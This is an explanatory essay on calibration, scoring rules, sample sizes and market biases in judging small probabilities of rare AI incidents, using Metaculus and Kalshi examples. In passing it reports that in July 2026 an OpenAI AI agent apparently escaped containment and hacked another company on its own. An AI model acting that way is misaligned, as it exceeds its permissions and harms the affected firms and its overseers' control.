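# How to Judge Small Probabilities of Rare AI Incidents, and What a 3 Percent Market Price Tells You

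## What a 3 percent forecast claims

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is. People publish these forecasts mainly on forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On forecasting platforms, they state a probability and are scored on it later. On prediction markets, they trade contracts on the event, and onlookers read the price as a probability. Both cover rare events involving AI, often with small probabilities. In October 2024, for example, the Metaculus page *IP theft from AI before 2025* showed a 1 percent chance that an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion would occur in a G20 country before 2025 and be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack.

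A closed question shows how hard such a number is to check. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was open for one day in December. In it, 29 forecasters estimated the chance that someone would report an AI system breaking into another computer system on its own before 2025. Their combined forecast was 5 percent, with a range of 3 to 15 percent. The question resolved no.

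Some of the 29 forecasters may have been bots. Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts by default, but this question was labeled as including them. The dates also fit Metaculus' *Q4 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024), in which only bots could forecast, so bots alone may have produced the 5 percent, though that would not change what it means.

The outcome is consistent with a forecast of 5 percent, but also with 1 percent or 15 percent. A no should occur nineteen times in twenty if the probability is 5 percent and seventeen times in twenty if it is 15 percent, so a single no can hardly show which forecast was right. The score does not help much, because after a no the lowest forecast always scores best, whether or not anyone had good reason to go that low. Metaculus gave the combined forecast a Baseline score of 93.0, on a logarithmic scale where 50 percent scores 0 and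 certainty in the right answer scores 100. The formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 1 percent would have scored about 98.6 and one of 15 percent about 76.6. If a report had come in, 5 percent would have scored about −332 and 1 percent about −564.

Later news does not settle the matter either. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI system had hacked into another AI company on its own, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates that attack to 11–13 July, about eighteen months after the question's deadline. The October 2024 Metaculus page had already put the same event at 95 percent "before 2033". Spread evenly over eight years, that comes to about 2 percent for each three-week period, so 5 percent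 for the last three weeks of 2024 was, if anything, high.

### Calibration and its neighbours

A set of forecasts is calibrated if, for every probability p that the forecaster uses, events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. Of 200 events given 3 percent, about 6 should happen. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, an analysis of 353 million trades on two prediction markets, applies the same definition to prices, so contracts that trade at 62 cents should pay out about 62 percent of the time. Metaculus claims in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its own platform is calibrated, with events forecast at 70 percent happening roughly 70 percent of the time. Calibration at 70 percent doesn't establish calibration at 3 percent, so a reader judging a 3 percent forecast needs the platform's record at 3 percent.

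A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. By Le's count, 38.1 percent of resolved markets on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, ended in yes. Someone who had forecast 38.1 percent for every one of those markets would have been perfectly calibrated across the exchange, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone tell which events to expect.

The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, which means giving higher numbers to events that happen than to events that do not. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* measured discrimination in a contest between ten professional forecasters and pgodzinai, the best bot of late 2024. Both sides looked well calibrated, but the professionals' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved yes than on questions that resolved no, compared with 26 points for the bot. The write-up attributes the professionals'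 better accuracy to this gap, although their lead in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079).

In that comparison, the lowest fifth of the professionals' forecasts averaged 2 percent, and the lowest fifth of the bot's averaged 7 percent. Both could be calibrated, because the two fifths may have contained different questions. But each fifth held only about twenty questions. If the forecasts were calibrated, fewer than one of the professionals' twenty would be expected to resolve yes, and one or two of the bot's. Testing small probabilities requires far more resolved questions.

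Accuracy means how close forecasts come to what happened, as measured by a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. It depends on calibration and discrimination, and on a single question it also depends on luck. One of the contest's questions was whether Nvidia would have the largest market value in the world at the end of 2024. The bot gave 3 percent, apparently because it used a figure of $1.2 trillion for the company's value. The professionals knew the real figure was $3.6 trillion and gave 72 percent. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot's forecast scored very well, and far better than the professionals' forecast, even though it rested on a mistake.

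A 3 percent forecast doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in that number. Suppose an engineer has long records showing that a machine fails in 3 percent of years. A colleague with a new machine thinks its yearly chance of failure is either 1 percent or 5 percent, considers the two equally likely, and so also forecasts 3 percent. The two forecasts are equivalent for a bet on the coming year. But if both machines fail, the engineer stays at 3 percent for the following year, while the colleague moves to about 4.3 percent, because a failure is five times as probable at the higher rate. After a year without a failure, the colleague's forecast drops only slightly, to 2.96 percent.

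The range of 3 to 15 percent shown on the December question presumably reflects how much the forecasters disagreed with each other. It doesn't measure this kind of confidence, because a group can agree closely on a number that none of its members has good grounds for.

### What a probability of a one-off event can mean

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which an event happens over a long run of similar cases. The December 2024 question was about a one-off event, which has no probability on this view until someone decides what group of cases it belongs to. It could be grouped with three-week periods in which companies used AI agents, questions about something happening for the first time, or Metaculus questions with three weeks to run. These groups would give different shares, and the event itself doesn't determine which one to use.

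One way around this is to imagine the repetitions. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* does so for five questions that all resolved yes, to which the bot pgodzinai had given probabilities of 12 to 23 percent. If the bot had been right "and we played out that world many times", all five would have resolved yes less than once in a thousand times. These were the bot's worst results relative to the professionals, so the figure makes its forecasting look worse than it was. Imagining repetitions helps explain what 12 percent means, but it gives no new way to check the forecast, because nobody can actually repeat the events.

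On the degree-of-belief view, a probability measures how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. Metaculus comes close to this view when it describes its probabilities as measuring forecasters' uncertainty about the outcome. For example, someone who believes an event has a 5 percent chance regards 5 cents as a fair price for a claim that pays 1 dollar if it happens. The view requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 5 percent to yes has to give 95 percent to no, and cannot consider a break-in before 2033 less probable than a break-in before 2025. One person can still say 1 percent and another 10 percent without either making an error of logic.

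If a probability is a degree of belief, a forecaster could give any number without being shown wrong, unless someone kept records. With records of many forecasts, we can check calibration by seeing whether the events given a 5 percent chance happened about one time in twenty. Both views of probability therefore need a set of cases. For a frequentist, the set of similar cases is part of what the number means, while on the belief view, other people use the forecaster's track record to decide how much weight to give the number. On either view, a single 5 percent forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

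### Choosing the set

Somebody then has to choose the set, and the choice can change the result. The person who put 38.1 percent on every Kalshi market looks reasonably well calibrated in sports, where 41.3 percent of markets resolved yes, but is 14 points too high in weather, where 24.0 percent did.

Real prices behave similarly. Le estimates that Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents came true about 89 percent of the time in politics and about 69 percent of the time in weather. Pooling the two partly cancels the errors and may make the 75-cent price look roughly accurate, even though it was too low for politics and too high for weather.

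Le sorts Kalshi's markets into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, and a contract on an AI incident, such as a break-in by an AI agent, doesn't fit naturally into any of these. Le's calibration estimates also exclude trades below 5 cents, so they don't cover a 3 percent price. A reader could compare the contract with all low-priced contracts on any subject, which gives many cases of doubtful relevance, or only with questions about AI incidents, which are relevant but few. No comparison set is neutral, but picking one after seeing the outcomes is a bad procedure, because almost any forecaster looks good on a set chosen that way.

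### Contracts, platforms and play money

An event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose one trades at 3 cents. Ignoring fees, a buyer who gives the event probability p expects a profit of p dollars minus 3 cents, so people who think the probability is above 3 percent have a reason to buy, and people who think it is below have a reason to sell. Their trades move the price to somewhere between their opinions, which is why people commonly read 3 cents as 3 percent. This reading is not exact even in theory. Le points to a 2006 result by the economist Charles Manski that prices need not equal traders' average belief when traders have different preferences.

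Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms, both offer such contracts. Metaculus forecasters instead submit probabilities without staking money, and compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash prizes. The platform takes a median of the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones.

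The difference between a market price and a median forecast matters when probabilities are small. A market weights opinions by the money behind them, so one rich and confident trader can move the price a long way, whereas one confident forecaster barely changes a median. If five people forecast 3, 4, 5, 15 and 30 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 11.4 percent. A reader who sees only the published median can't tell that two of the five were much more worried.

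Manifold stands between the two designs. Its users buy and sell shares, as on a market, so its probabilities are prices, but they trade mostly with play money that they cannot cash out. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* copied the long-dated version of the Metaculus question and at one point stood at 88 percent for "before 2033". On the same page, Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the "true probability". Nobody can observe the true probability of a one-off event, so this presumably means that groups of forecasts came within about 4 points of how often the events happened. A 4-point error would be minor for a 50 percent forecast but larger than a 3 percent forecast itself, and an average over all forecasts does not show how large the error is for forecasts near 3 percent.

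All of these numbers depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for resolving a question as yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. The December forecast was the probability that somebody would report a break-in, so a break-in that nobody noticed would have counted as a no.

### Why 1, 3 and 10 percent are different numbers

People tend to hear all three as "unlikely". The differences between them can matter a lot for a decision, because expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) grows in proportion to the probability.

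Suppose a company would lose $50 million if an AI agent it runs broke into a customer's systems in the coming year, and a $1 million safeguard would prevent this. The safeguard breaks even if the probability of a break-in is 2 percent. At 1 percent, the expected loss is $500,000, so the safeguard costs more than it saves. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $5 million, and the company should ask whether to run the agent at all.

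So an error of two percentage points, which would be trivial in an election forecast near 50 percent, reverses the decision here. Disagreement doesn't always change the decision, though. If the advisers' estimates ranged from 3 to 15 percent, as on the December question, they would all favour the safeguard, and the company wouldn't need to find out who was right. If a $50 million loss would bankrupt the company, it might sensibly pay for the safeguard even at 1 percent.

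## How many outcomes a test of 3 percent needs

A company can check whether its adviser's 3 percent should have been 1 percent by comparing the adviser's past forecasts with what happened. At small probabilities this takes hundreds of resolved questions, because nearly all of them resolve no, and a no is weak evidence about which small number was right.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 3 percent chance to each of 30 independent events, and 3 percent is the true probability of each. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97³⁰, or 40 percent. The binomial distribution gives the chances of the other results. If each of n events has probability p, the chance that exactly k of them happen is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from n. Here the chance is 37 percent for one event, 17 percent for two and 6 percent for three or more. So even when all 30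 forecasts are correct, the most likely result is that none of the events happens. If the true probability were 0.1 percent, a forecaster who said 3 percent would get the same result 97 percent of the time.

Statisticians usually put a record like this through a significance test. They assume the forecast is right, calculate how often a result at least as extreme would occur, and reject the forecast if the answer is 5 percent or less. Thirty noes are far too few to reject 3 percent as too high. That takes 99 straight noes, because a correct 3 percent forecast would produce 98 in a row 5.05 percent of the time and 99 in a row 4.90 percent of the time. Rejecting 3 percent as too low can take fewer questions. Four yeses among 30 questions are enough, since a correct 3 percent forecast would produce four or more only about 1 percent of the time.

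If all 30 questions resolve no, that does not rule out much higher probabilities either. With a true probability of 9 percent, this would still happen about 6 percent of the time, so the result is compatible with 9 percent as well as with 3 percent and 0.1 percent.

### Telling 3 percent from its neighbours

Even 99 questions make a poor test. If the true probability is 1 percent, the chance that all 99 answers are no is only 37 percent. With even one yes, the test can't reject the 3 percent forecast. The chance that a test rejects a wrong forecast is its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. The following counts are the smallest that reach 80 percent power, calculated from the binomial distribution with the 5 percent cut-off.

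| True probability | Independent questions needed | Reject 3 percent if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 303 | 4 or fewer resolve yes |
| 6 percent | 282 | 14 or more resolve yes |
| 10 percent | 66 | 5 or more resolve yes |

The normal approximation, a common shortcut, gives roughly 330 questions to tell 3 percent from 1 percent, 260 to tell it from 6 percent, and 1,600 to tell it from 2 percent. The approximation is slightly off because yeses come in whole numbers and their distribution is lopsided when they are rare. All these counts assume that the analyst decides beforehand whether to test for a forecast that is too high or one that is too low. Testing for both takes more questions.

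*What are we weighting for?* (2020), a paper on why people seem to overweight rare events, explains why these numbers are so large. As events get rarer, the absolute error in an estimate of their probability shrinks, but the error relative to the probability grows. With 100 independent questions, the standard error on a 50 percent probability is 5 percentage points, a tenth of the probability. On a 3 percent probability it is 1.7 points, more than half the probability. The paper adds that a cautious person with little data may sensibly estimate a rare event's probability above its observed frequency, so a forecast above zero can still be reasonable after thirty questions have all resolved "no".

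Nobody is likely to issue 303 forecasts of exactly 3 percent. Analysts can instead pool all forecasts between, say, 1 and 5 percent, add up the probabilities, and compare the total with the number of yes outcomes. Pooling makes the sample larger but the test weaker, because errors can cancel, as they did in the pooled Kalshi prices. For example, if every event has a 3 percent chance, a forecaster who gives 1 percent to half of them and 5 percent to the other half will probably pass.

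### What one outcome is worth

A significance test assesses a whole record of outcomes, while the likelihood ratio measures what each outcome contributes. The ratio is how many times more probable an outcome is under one forecast than under another. A yes is three times as probable under a 3 percent forecast as under a 1 percent forecast, so it favours 3 percent by 3 to 1. A no has probability 0.99 under 1 percent and 0.97 under 3 percent, so it favours 1 percent by only 1.02 to 1.

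For independent questions, the ratios multiply. About 54 noes cancel one yes, because 1.0206 to the power of 54 is about 3. Three yeses in 100 questions, the expected number if 3 percent is correct, favours 3 percent over 1 percent by only 3.7 to 1. One yes in 100 favours 1 percent by 2.5 to 1. Nine yeses in 300 favours 3 percent by about 52 to 1, which is strong evidence by most people's standards.

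A single yes is more informative when the rival forecast is much higher. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that a forecaster's 3 percent is right and thinks that otherwise the true figure is 30 percent. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of 3 percent. A yes is ten times as probable under 30 percent as under 3 percent, so it would shift the odds to 10 to 9 in favour of 30 percent. A no would shift them only to about 12.5 to 1 in favour of 3 percent.

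One surprise can be a good reason to take a higher probability seriously if someone had grounds for it before the event, but it can't show that the forecaster was wrong. Someone who correctly gives 3 percent to each of 100 independent events has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one happen, and a reader who hears only about the surprise doesn't know how many of the other events didn't happen. It is also easy to choose a competing estimate afterwards. A yes favours "this was bound to happen" over 3 percent by 33 to 1, and people can make that claim after any surprise.

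A real case comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups thought it unlikely, but the outcome favours the experts by about 3.7 to 1, which is no stronger evidence than the three yeses in 100 above.

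On each of the tournament's three other questions about AI benchmarks, the experts gave what happened roughly two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast AI models improved after 2022, so a forecaster who underestimated that would have been wrong on all four. The four ratios therefore can't be multiplied as if the outcomes were independent, which would give a nearly decisive ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, on subjects from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields.

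### When questions share causes

Questions about AI incidents are likely to have the same problem. Many would concern the same few companies and their models, and one flaw in a widely used model could turn several questions to yes within weeks. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that carry as much information as a larger set of related ones. If every pair among n questions has the same correlation ρ, it is

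n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 100 questions carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.1 matters when events are rare. If two events each have a 3 percent chance and their correlation is 0.1, the chance of one rises to 12.7 percent once the other has happened. The 0.1 is an assumption for illustration, and the true figure for AI incidents could be lower or higher.

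Adding more questions with the same correlation barely helps. A thousand of them give as much information as 9.9 independent questions, and no number of them gives more than 10 would. A platform therefore can't match the 303 independent questions needed to tell 3 percent from 1 percent unless it adds questions with separate causes. If the questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between groups, the design effect is 1.9, and about 576 questions give as much information as 303 independent ones.

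Dependence between questions also changes what a correct forecaster's record looks like. Suppose there are 100 questions about AI incidents each year. In most years, each question has a 1 percent chance of resolving yes. In one year out of eight, on average, a flaw in a popular model raises the chance to 17 percent for all of them, and nobody can predict which year it will be. Over the long run 3 percent of the questions resolve yes, so a forecaster who always says 3 percent is calibrated. The correlation between two questions in the same year is about 0.1. All 100 questions resolve no in about 32 percent of years, compared with 5 percent if they were independent. An analyst who ignored the correlation would therefore reject a correct forecast as too high in about one year out of three. In a bad year, about 17 questions would resolve yes, and the same forecast would look far too low.

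Adding forecasters doesn't add outcomes either. The 29 forecasts on the December 2024 question about an AI break-in all have the same single outcome, a no. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics but treated its sample as 380 questions, because forecasts on the same question rise and fall together. Even that count assumes the questions were independent of each other. Metaculus makes a rougher adjustment in its tournaments, typically giving less weight to a question that is highly correlated with others, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

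### How two scores treat 1, 3 and 10 percent

Platforms commonly rank forecasters by the Brier score or the logarithmic score (log score). For a forecast p, the Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better.

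Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus illustrates this with a forecast of whether a fair die will show a six. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster would average 0.80 by saying 5 percent and only 0.72 by honestly saying 17 percent. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54. Without a proper score, forecasters of rare events would have a reason to report probabilities lower than they believe.

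Metaculus's Baseline score for the December 2024 forecast is a rescaled log score. On that scale, a forecast of 3 percent scores about 96 if the question resolves no (100 × (1 + log₂ 0.97)) and about −406 if it resolves yes (100 × (1 + log₂ 0.03)).

| Forecast | Brier, no | Brier, yes | Log, no | Log, yes | Baseline, no | Baseline, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.010 | −4.61 | 98.6 | −564 |
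| 3 percent | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | −0.030 | −3.51 | 95.6 | −406 |
| 10 percent | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | −0.105 | −2.30 | 84.8 | −232 |

Forecasts of 1 and 3 percent get nearly the same Brier score. The scores differ by 0.0008 if the event doesn't happen and by 0.039 if it does. That is less than the difference between forecasts of 60 and 70 percent when the event happens, which is 0.07. On the log score, when the event happens, the difference between 1 and 3 percent is about seven times as large as the difference between 60 and 70 percent.

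That makes the log score more sensitive to small probabilities, but it also means one event can decide a ranking. As of November 2023, the average Baseline score on Metaculus was 13. A forecaster with that average needs about 31 questions to make up for the −406 from a yes after a 3 percent forecast. At 0.1 percent, the lowest forecast the platform accepts, a yes scores −897, which takes about 69 questions to make up. After a no, the forecasters' scores barely differ. On the December break-in question, the combined forecast's Peer score was 1.2, so its log score was only 0.012 better than the other forecasters' average.

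If all the questions are about rare events, the choice of score matters less than one might think. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 30 questions, one always saying 1 percent and the other 3 percent. If every question resolves no, the first forecaster wins on both scores. If even one resolves yes, the second wins on both, because a yes changes the gap between them about fifty times as much as a no. If the true probability is 3 percent and the questions are independent, all 30 will resolve no about 40 percent of the time, and the forecaster who says 1 percent will win.

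Chance also affects the Brier score itself. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) stresses that with few cases, the score can be well above its expected value by luck alone. Thirty correct forecasts of 3 percent have an average Brier score of 0.0009 if none of the events happens, 0.032 if one does and 0.064 if two do, even though the forecasts are equally good each time.

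The Brier and log scores differ most over forecasts of exactly zero. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) gives the example of an event with a 10 percent chance of happening every day. One forecaster always says 0 and another always says 25 percent. If the event happens on 10 of 100 days, their total Brier scores are 10 and 11.25, where lower is better, and always saying 10 percent would have scored 9. (The paper prints 1 and 2.25, the amounts above 9.) The forecaster who always says 0 therefore does better than the one who says 25 percent, despite calling the event impossible and being wrong ten times. On the log score, the forecaster who says 0 drops to minus infinity the first time the event happens and can never recover.

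Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, found that 7 of 163 participants in the 2022 tournament put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0. Predicting that nothing will happen can do well over a short period. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, and the Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the many questions about improbable events, which did not happen.

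*The problem with the Brier score* concludes that meteorologists should replace the score, which they had used for more than 50 years, with scores based on likelihood, such as the log score, partly because these properly penalise forecasts of 0 and 1. Friedman and colleagues chose the Brier score because forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent made up 19 percent of their data, and a single wrong one would have received an infinite penalty under the log score. When they used the log score as a check, they first changed those forecasts to 1 and 99 percent. This is reasonable, but it erases some of the distinctions near zero that a test of small probabilities is meant to examine. For a platform that wants to learn about 3 percent forecasts, the log score with a floor such as Metaculus' seems the better choice, provided nobody reads much into a ranking that depends on a single question resolving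 yes.

### Whether fine distinctions near zero carry information

If it is hard to distinguish 1 percent from 3 percent using outcomes, forecasters may be unable to tell them apart too. One way to check is to round their forecasts coarsely and see whether accuracy falls. Friedman and colleagues did this with the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts on world politics between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into seven equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the Brier scores of the original and rounded forecasts. Everything from 0 to 14 percent became about 7 percent. If a forecaster's 1 percent and 12 percent had meant the same thing, rounding them would have reduced accuracy very little.

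In the lowest and highest bins, blurring made the Brier scores of superforecasters, defined here as the top 2 percent of performers each year, worse by 86 percent on average and 32 percent at the median. In the bin around 50 percent, their average loss was only 1.8 percent. For forecasters as a whole, blurring in the lowest bin made Brier scores 3.4 percent worse on average but 0.5 percent better at the median. It improved their log scores both on average and at the median, where the gain was 7.5 percent. The paper attributes this to the log score's severe penalty for near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. Many ordinary forecasters evidently gave probabilities too close to zero, so raising these to 7 percent offset their overconfidence.

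Jeffrey Friedman, the lead author, said more broadly in remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. The figures support this for superforecasters but, at least near zero, not for other forecasters.

Those percentages also make the superforecasters' loss look larger than it is, because they are changes relative to already tiny scores. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 1 percent has a Brier score of 0.0001, and rounding it to 7 percent raises the score about fiftyfold. The absolute increase is 0.005, less than the increase from saying 61 instead of 60 percent about the same event. A commenter on *precision of sets of forecasts*, a LessWrong post about measuring how precise forecasters are, points out that whether rounding is judged harmful depends heavily on the scoring rule,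 and the reversal among ordinary forecasters supports this.

Some small probabilities are also easy to estimate. If nothing is going on by Thursday, a leader is very unlikely to lose office by Friday. Friedman and colleagues classed about 109,000 forecasts in the data as "lay-ups", meaning that they were made within two weeks of a question's closing and were no more than 5 percent away from certainty. They analysed these separately and found that the benefits of precision generally held at longer horizons too. But the average forecast was made 76 days before closing, and the study had no horizons of several years, which many questions about AI risks involve.

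The experiment also used bins much wider than the gap between 1 and 3 percent. The authors worked out how many equal bins each person's forecasts could support before finer ones stopped making a detectable difference. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, which makes each bin about 9 percentage points wide. That average covers the whole scale, and forecasters may do better near the ends. The authors also tried the US intelligence community's official scale, which has a narrow bin for forecasts up to 5 percent. Rounding to it worsened superforecasters' scores by 6.1 percent on average, but that figure covers forecasts of every size. So there is decent evidence that the best forecasters can separate 1 percent from 10, but hardly any about whether they can separate 1 from 3.

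There is even less evidence about forecasts of lower probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one of the institute's surveys, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in a "1-in-X" chance after seeing examples such as the risk of dying from lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it's unclear which made the difference, and practised forecasters may be less easily swayed. Still, some people who answer a few percent on a scale from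 0 to 100 probably mean only that the event is unlikely.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) says that people tend to ignore very improbable events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. The post proposes checking whether top forecasters' tiny probabilities are consistent with each other, asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as a lightning strike, and testing their accuracy in simulated worlds where the experimenter knows the true probabilities. A simulation could supply the hundreds of independent outcomes that real AI incidents can't, but skill at judging a simulated world might not carry over to judging whether an AI agent will break into a company's systems next year.

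## Why a price of 3 cents need not mean 3 percent

Many people rely on a market price to judge a small probability because outcomes so rarely show whether the probability was right. They reason that traders can profit from a wrong price. If 3 cents is too low, traders can buy yes contracts. If it is too high, they can pay 97 cents for a no contract, which pays 1 dollar if the event does not happen. If the true probability is 1 percent, that no contract is worth 99 cents on average. They expect such trades to move the price until it matches the probability.

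This argument assumes that some traders know roughly what the probability is, that they can trade as much as they like at no cost, that waiting for the outcome costs them nothing, and that a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. These assumptions are reasonable for a popular contract on tonight's football match, but all of them are doubtful for a 3-cent AI incident contract with a year left to run. Even if they held, the price would give only the probability that the contract resolves to yes under its criteria.

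### What waiting costs

Someone who bets against an unlikely event has to put up nearly the whole dollar. According to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*, 1 dollar of collateral backs every pair of yes and no contracts on that exchange. If the yes side pays 3 cents, the no side pays the other 97. Even if the event is impossible, the no side earns only 3 cents on 97, or 3.1 percent. A savings account that pays 4 percent earns more over a year, without the risk.

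More generally, let x be the price of yes in dollars, p the trader's probability, r the yearly return available elsewhere and T the number of years left. A no contract costs 1 − x and pays 1 dollar with probability 1 − p. In the savings account, the same money would grow to (1 − x) × (1 + r)ᵀ. Betting on no is worthwhile only if 1 − p is larger than that, which means that the yes price must be above

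1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

With p = 0, r = 4 percent and one year to go, the threshold is 3.85 cents. A trader who is certain the event can't happen therefore has no financial reason to bet against it at 3 cents. The table gives the threshold for other probabilities and waiting times, again with a 4 percent return elsewhere.

| Time left | Event is impossible | Probability 1 percent | Probability 3 percent |
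|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.33 cents | 1.32 cents | 3.32 cents |
| 6 months | 1.94 cents | 2.92 cents | 4.88 cents |
| 1 year | 3.85 cents | 4.81 cents | 6.73 cents |
| 3 years | 11.10 cents | 11.99 cents | 13.77 cents |

Traders who sell before the end still forgo the interest on their money. Suppose the price of an impossible event follows the table and falls from 3.85 to 1.94 cents over six months. Someone who buys no at the start and sells it after six months earns 2 percent, the same as the savings account would have paid. The falling price might make it look as if traders had become less worried about the event, even though nobody had changed their mind.

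Informed people stop betting on no when the price is below the threshold, but the price won't rise to the threshold unless somebody wants to buy yes. Yes buyers also have to wait for a payout, although they tie up much less money. Three cents in the savings account would grow to 3.12 cents in a year, so buying yes at 3 cents makes sense only for someone who puts the probability above 3.12 percent.

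Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modelled a whole market on this reasoning. Each trader has a fixed budget and a belief about the event, and values a dollar at the end of the contract at 1/b of a dollar today, where b is greater than 1. At a yes price x, traders buy yes if their probability is above x × b and no if it is below 1 − (1 − x) × b. Everyone in between stays out, which with b = 1.1 and a price of 20 cents means everyone between 12 and 22 percent. This range extends much further below the price than above it, so under fairly general conditions more sellers than buyers drop out and the price rises. The reverse happens at high prices. Waiting therefore moves prices towards 50 cents, even if traders' beliefs are accurate. The result is a favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced and likely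 ones underpriced.

To test the model, Page and Clemen used 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange of the 2000s. Events priced at 20 cents happened about 15.3 percent of the time, and the bias was stronger more than 100 days before a contract ended. That fits the model, but Page and Clemen point out that late prices could also be more accurate because information improves as the end approaches.

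The model works less well near zero. With interest at 5 percent and a year or more to go, it implies that nobody should trade below about 5 cents, but people on Intrade did. Prices very close to zero also looked roughly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that the people still trading there may enjoy gambling or want to send the public a signal through the price. They also warn that the apparent accuracy may be partly an illusion, because a price near zero has little room to be too high. A 3-cent price can overstate the probability by at most 3 percentage points, but that error could account for the entire price.

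### Exchanges that pay interest

An exchange can remove much of this cost by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.50 percent a year on cash and positions, down from 4.05 percent when it began paying interest. To qualify, customers must be in the United States or its territories and keep an average balance of at least $250. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that offers access to several prediction markets, advertised 3.13 percent on the value of forecast contracts in July 2026.

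If the exchange pays 3.5 percent interest and a patient trader could earn 4 percent elsewhere, waiting costs only half a percentage point a year. With a year to go, betting against an impossible event is then worthwhile at any price above 0.5 cents, compared with 3.85 cents if the exchange paid no interest. A 3-cent price on an impossible event should therefore attract sellers on Kalshi.

Polymarket pays traders 4 percent on the positions they hold, "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but only for selected events. In March 2026 the list had thirteen events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, so traders who bet against an AI incident there would have received nothing to offset the cost of tying up their money.

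Bank interest may not be enough to remove the bias. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, and its long-term prices were still biased. Page and Clemen offer two reasons. People who enjoy betting may dislike having their money locked up for a year, and a skilled trader who makes 2 percent per trade could earn more than 10 percent by trading five times with the same money. The people best able to correct the price may therefore have the least reason to do so. If a skilled trader requires 10 percent a year and Kalshi pays 3.5 percent, the threshold for an impossible event is back up to 6.1 cents.

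### Fees, price steps and spreads

Exchanges typically distinguish makers, who post offers and wait, from takers, who accept posted offers. On Kalshi, the standard taker fee in dollars is 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), where C is the number of contracts and P is the price. This formula is in the fee schedule that Kalshi filed with its regulator in 2022, and it still fits the figures that 0xinsider, a prediction market website, gives from the February 2026 schedule.

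For 100 contracts at 3 cents, the fee is 20.37 cents, which Kalshi rounds up to 21. A yes buyer stakes $3, so the fee adds 7 percent to the cost. A no buyer pays the same 21 cents on a stake of $97 but can win at most $3, so the fee takes 7 percent of the best possible profit. An informed taker will therefore buy yes only if the probability is above about 3.2 percent, and no only if it is below about 2.8 percent.

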